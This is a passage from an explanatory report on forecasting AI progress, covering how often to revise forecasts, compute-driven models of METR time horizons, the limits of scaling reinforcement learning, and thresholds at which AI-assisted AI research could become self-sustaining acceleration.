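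More data always reduce the standard error in this formula, but a forecast of a date can still become less certain. AI Futures Project explains that if progress is slower than expected, the remaining uncertainty spreads over more years.

The same method gives a rough check on the November revision. This assumes that the August model had a median speed-up of 1.2x and a 4% chance of 1.7x or more, and that METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is a 90% interval. Combining the two on a log scale gives METR's evidence 38% of the weight and produces a speed-up of about 1.4x. Keeping only simulations that match 1.7x puts all the weight on METR's estimate. That would make sense if the surprise is evidence that the August model was badly wrong, as the group thought it was. But the remaining simulations would still come from a model with the same flaws.

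### When to revise

Forecasters who weight the data correctly reach the same estimate however often they update. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, one quarter of new data gives an estimate of the yearly growth rate with a standard error of 0.6 OOM. When combined with the old estimate above, the new one should get 4% of the weight. Four such updates give the year's data 14% of the weight, the same as a single annual update would. Frequent revision therefore does harm mainly when forecasters give the newest data too much weight, and infrequent revision when someone has to make a decision between updates.

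Forecasters who revise at each major model release use new evidence soonest, and that evidence can suggest faster or slower progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. But one model is a noisy observation, as the apparent break at Claude Mythos Preview showed. Forecasters who wait for releases may also fail to react to a long gap between them, which is evidence of slower progress.

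A quarterly schedule avoids both problems because the forecaster does not choose the date in response to the news, but it can be hard to keep. In April the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but it published the next one 136 days later, after finishing other work and changing its model. A fixed date also encourages forecasters to change something even when a quarter's data contain little information.

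Survey waves collect many opinions and repeat the same questions, which makes changes in the answers easier to compare, but their results arrive late. AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers reviewed it.

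The last option is to revise when a forecast's error passes a limit. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a revision prompted by such an error. Redwood Research had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but they were around 20 times as long.

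Revising a forecast only when an indicator moves outside its expected range catches large errors quickly and leaves the forecast unchanged otherwise. A slow change can stay within that range for a long time, so the method works best alongside scheduled reviews. Forecasters also need to choose the indicators and their ranges in advance. If they track ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will trigger a revision when nothing has changed.

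## How AI progress differs from the processes standard models assume

A forecaster who extends a fitted line, or uses a random walk with drift, assumes that the average growth rate stays constant, that each year's shock is independent of the others, that the measure keeps its meaning, and that the forecast has no effect on the data. AI progress violates all four assumptions to some degree. Sarma and colleagues add that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

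### Growth that depends on spending decisions

Training compute grows because companies buy more of it, and they decide how much to buy partly based on recent results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI companies get most of their budgets from investors with expectations of future growth, rather than from current revenue. An unusually good model can therefore attract money that makes training compute grow faster. In a random walk, by contrast, a good year raises the level of the series but doesn't affect later growth.

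Forecasts of AI progress influence the investment that drives it. If investors believe that compute will keep growing 5x a year and that the resulting models will be profitable, they are more likely to pay for the data centres that make the forecast come true. Public reactions can slow that construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

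Developers also change which input they increase. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI likewise attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute. A forecaster who fitted capability to pre-training compute would have expected these models to be no better than GPT-4o. Capability growth comes from several sources, each with its own limits, and the slope of the trend does not show which one is active.

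### A few uneven records

Few AI models set records, and the gaps between them are irregular. These are the first four reasoning models to do so on Epoch AI's capabilities index:

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Days since last record | Implied points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | 136.6 | | |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | 7 |
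| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | 55 |

The 90% interval for o1-mini alone is five points wide, about twice as large as each of the last two steps. Choosing only record-setters also favours models that scored too high by chance, and these then exclude later models that are really better.

AI models' errors around the growth trend are correlated because developers buy the same chips, copy each other's methods and train for the same benchmarks. If the errors of ten models from the same period have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of about two independent models. The simple bootstrap resamples models as if they were independent, so its confidence interval is too narrow.

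Developers also have models they have not released, so data on released models alone is incomplete. Globaia reports that METR's benchmark trend for Anthropic is higher than the one Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

### Measures that depend on the trend

The assumption of a fixed measure fails most clearly for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's main idea as tying capability to an outside scale, human working time, but the measured horizon still depends on the set of tasks. Standard models have no term for a change of test, such as METR's in January 2026, so they count its effect on the doubling time as faster progress.

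*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very fast AI progress, warns that most compute estimates for the largest recent training runs are uncertain and informal, and that estimates of other trends, such as the rate of efficiency gains, may have influenced them.

An estimate of efficiency growth is circular if it relies on compute figures that were inferred by assuming a rate of efficiency growth. Suppose a new model performs as well as one from two years earlier would have with 100 times the compute. An analyst who assumes that efficiency grows 3x a year attributes a factor of 9 to better methods and infers that compute grew 11-fold. Anyone who later uses that figure to estimate efficiency growth will get 3x a year again, even if efficiency actually grew 6x a year and compute only 2.8-fold. Only direct evidence of compute, such as the number of chips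 and the length of the training run, can reveal the error, and Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

### Forecasting from planned compute

Refitting a curve does not solve these problems, because the curve leaves out the causes of the trend. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, but cautioned that slower growth in compute or AI's contribution to research could change the trend. The main alternative is to model what drives the trend and forecast those drivers.

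Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute developers use for experiments. F is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a horizon. In the second equation, better methods come from experiments. A higher β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a higher λ means extra experiments help more.

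Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Efficiency must therefore grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, with both rates measured in logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that efficiency growth approaches this value within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, then

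horizon growth = γ·(1 + λ/β)·compute growth

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon increases when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

The usual forecast of effective compute assumes that efficiency grows independently of compute. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2x a year and efficiency kept growing 3x, effective compute would still grow 6x a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency growth would also fall, to 1.6x, and effective compute would grow only 3.2x a year.

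To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses nearly the same methods at every size. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimated γ at about 0.45. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the test decisive.

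### Predicted delays and weak points

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added the company's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under these plans, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the resulting forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the year the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

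Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If growth falls to half its old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began arrives one year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late.

Time horizons have recently grown faster than the model predicts, which is its largest weakness. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate over the whole period, so compute would have to grow about 6.9x a year to match METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew roughly 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the model predicts a doubling time of about six months. METR's change of tasks explains part of the gap, but horizons also grew faster on the old test.

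The model also assumes that only compute limits the search for better methods, which rules out large gains from AI researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. In a rough calculation, halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems could do far more research with the same number of chips, the predicted delays would be too long.

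Assuming constant shares of compute for training and experiments is another simplification. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, though the share varied by company. A developer short of compute could move chips from experiments to training and postpone the slowdown.

One check suggests longer delays instead. The largest models in the two families gained slightly less from extra compute than the straight line predicts. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for these diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

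The compute path may be the least reliable input, since OpenAI can change its plans whenever results or funding change. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative and provide an online tool where users can enter another path. The model is more useful for showing what a given slowdown would do than for predicting when one will happen.

### The case for a temporary acceleration

In the earlier tests, progress was faster after 2024 on several measures, although compute growth did not clearly rise. One explanation is that reinforcement learning initially used such a small share of compute that developers could scale it up very quickly at little cost.

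Epoch AI made an early version of this argument soon after OpenAI released o3, which used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1 had four months earlier. Published figures for other models suggested that reinforcement learning could still be scaled up. DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, and the share for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was below 1%. As in its later analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning compute might be able to grow faster than total training compute for only about a year.

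The cost of the next increase shows why. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r):

| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Increase in total compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.8x |
| Equal | 5.5x |
| Ten times as much | 9.2x |

xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached equal shares in July 2025. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated that November that reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold while at most doubling total training cost. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap growth ended.

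Ord also argues that reinforcement learning yields poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the second slope is half as steep, so matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Longer answers improve scores with less extra compute, but the developer must pay for that compute every time someone uses the model.

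A more pessimistic version predicts a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that base models have already levelled off and that reasoning only extended growth temporarily. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and argues that the data support the S-curve about as well as exponential growth. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, so a few recent models with long horizons largely determine where the curve levels off.

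Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord on two points. His estimate comes from a few data points on charts, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scales, one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as another. The cost of running a model at a fixed capability also falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Lower costs for existing capabilities do not show that the frontier will keep advancing at the same speed.

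The slowdown had not appeared on Epoch AI's capabilities index by June 2026, when records were still close to the trend line of 14 points a year. This is evidence against an early end to the fast trend, but it does not refute the arithmetic of shares, because the slope can stay stable when one source of growth replaces another. Developers may have found better reinforcement learning tasks, or they may have returned to larger pre-training runs, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pre-training problems.

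A temporary acceleration would also have a lasting effect. After two years with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 196, horizons would be 3.6 times longer than on the old trend. If growth then returned to the old rate, every later milestone would arrive about a year earlier.

### Feedback from AI to AI research

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them, so AI progress can speed up further progress. This feedback probably did not start the 2024 acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive.

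In their model, the path of growth depends on how much faster algorithmic efficiency improves when its level rises by 1%, with human labour, compute and other outside inputs held fixed. If it improves less than 1% faster, growth slows over time. If it improves more than 1% faster, growth speeds up by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Growth stays constant only if it improves exactly 1% faster.

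Past growth could stay steady because companies kept adding researchers and chips, which offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. The constant drift in a standard model therefore partly reflects steady growth in research effort, and it need not continue when that growth changes.

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

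The first term is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. The third is estimated at 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI score. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a gain of about 11x. They also think the survey overstates the gain, and conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to reach the threshold, although it seems to be growing.

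The threshold is also uncertain, and would be lower if better methods account for more of the past rise in capability. The regression behind the 6.5 resembles the Rosetta Stone fit to all models. Using the fit to three Llama families instead would lower the threshold to roughly 12%, and the fit to Llama 3.1 alone would lower it to about 9%. Research effort may have grown faster than 3x recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

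Two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests stronger feedback but does not measure the middle term. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, by contrast, expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and compute also adds waste and repetition.

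If feedback did become strong, a constant-growth model would predict milestones too late, by an increasing amount. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an illustrative simulation that starts with an automated coder and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A straight line fitted to quarterly values from the first year would put the end at month 42, two years too late. Giving more weight to recent data would reduce the error but not remove it, because the growth rate would keep rising after each new estimate.

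Forecasters could make the opposite error if feedback produces only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, but no further progress on it could take the total below 50%. A forecaster who re-estimated the trend during the spurt would extend a growth rate that was about to fall.
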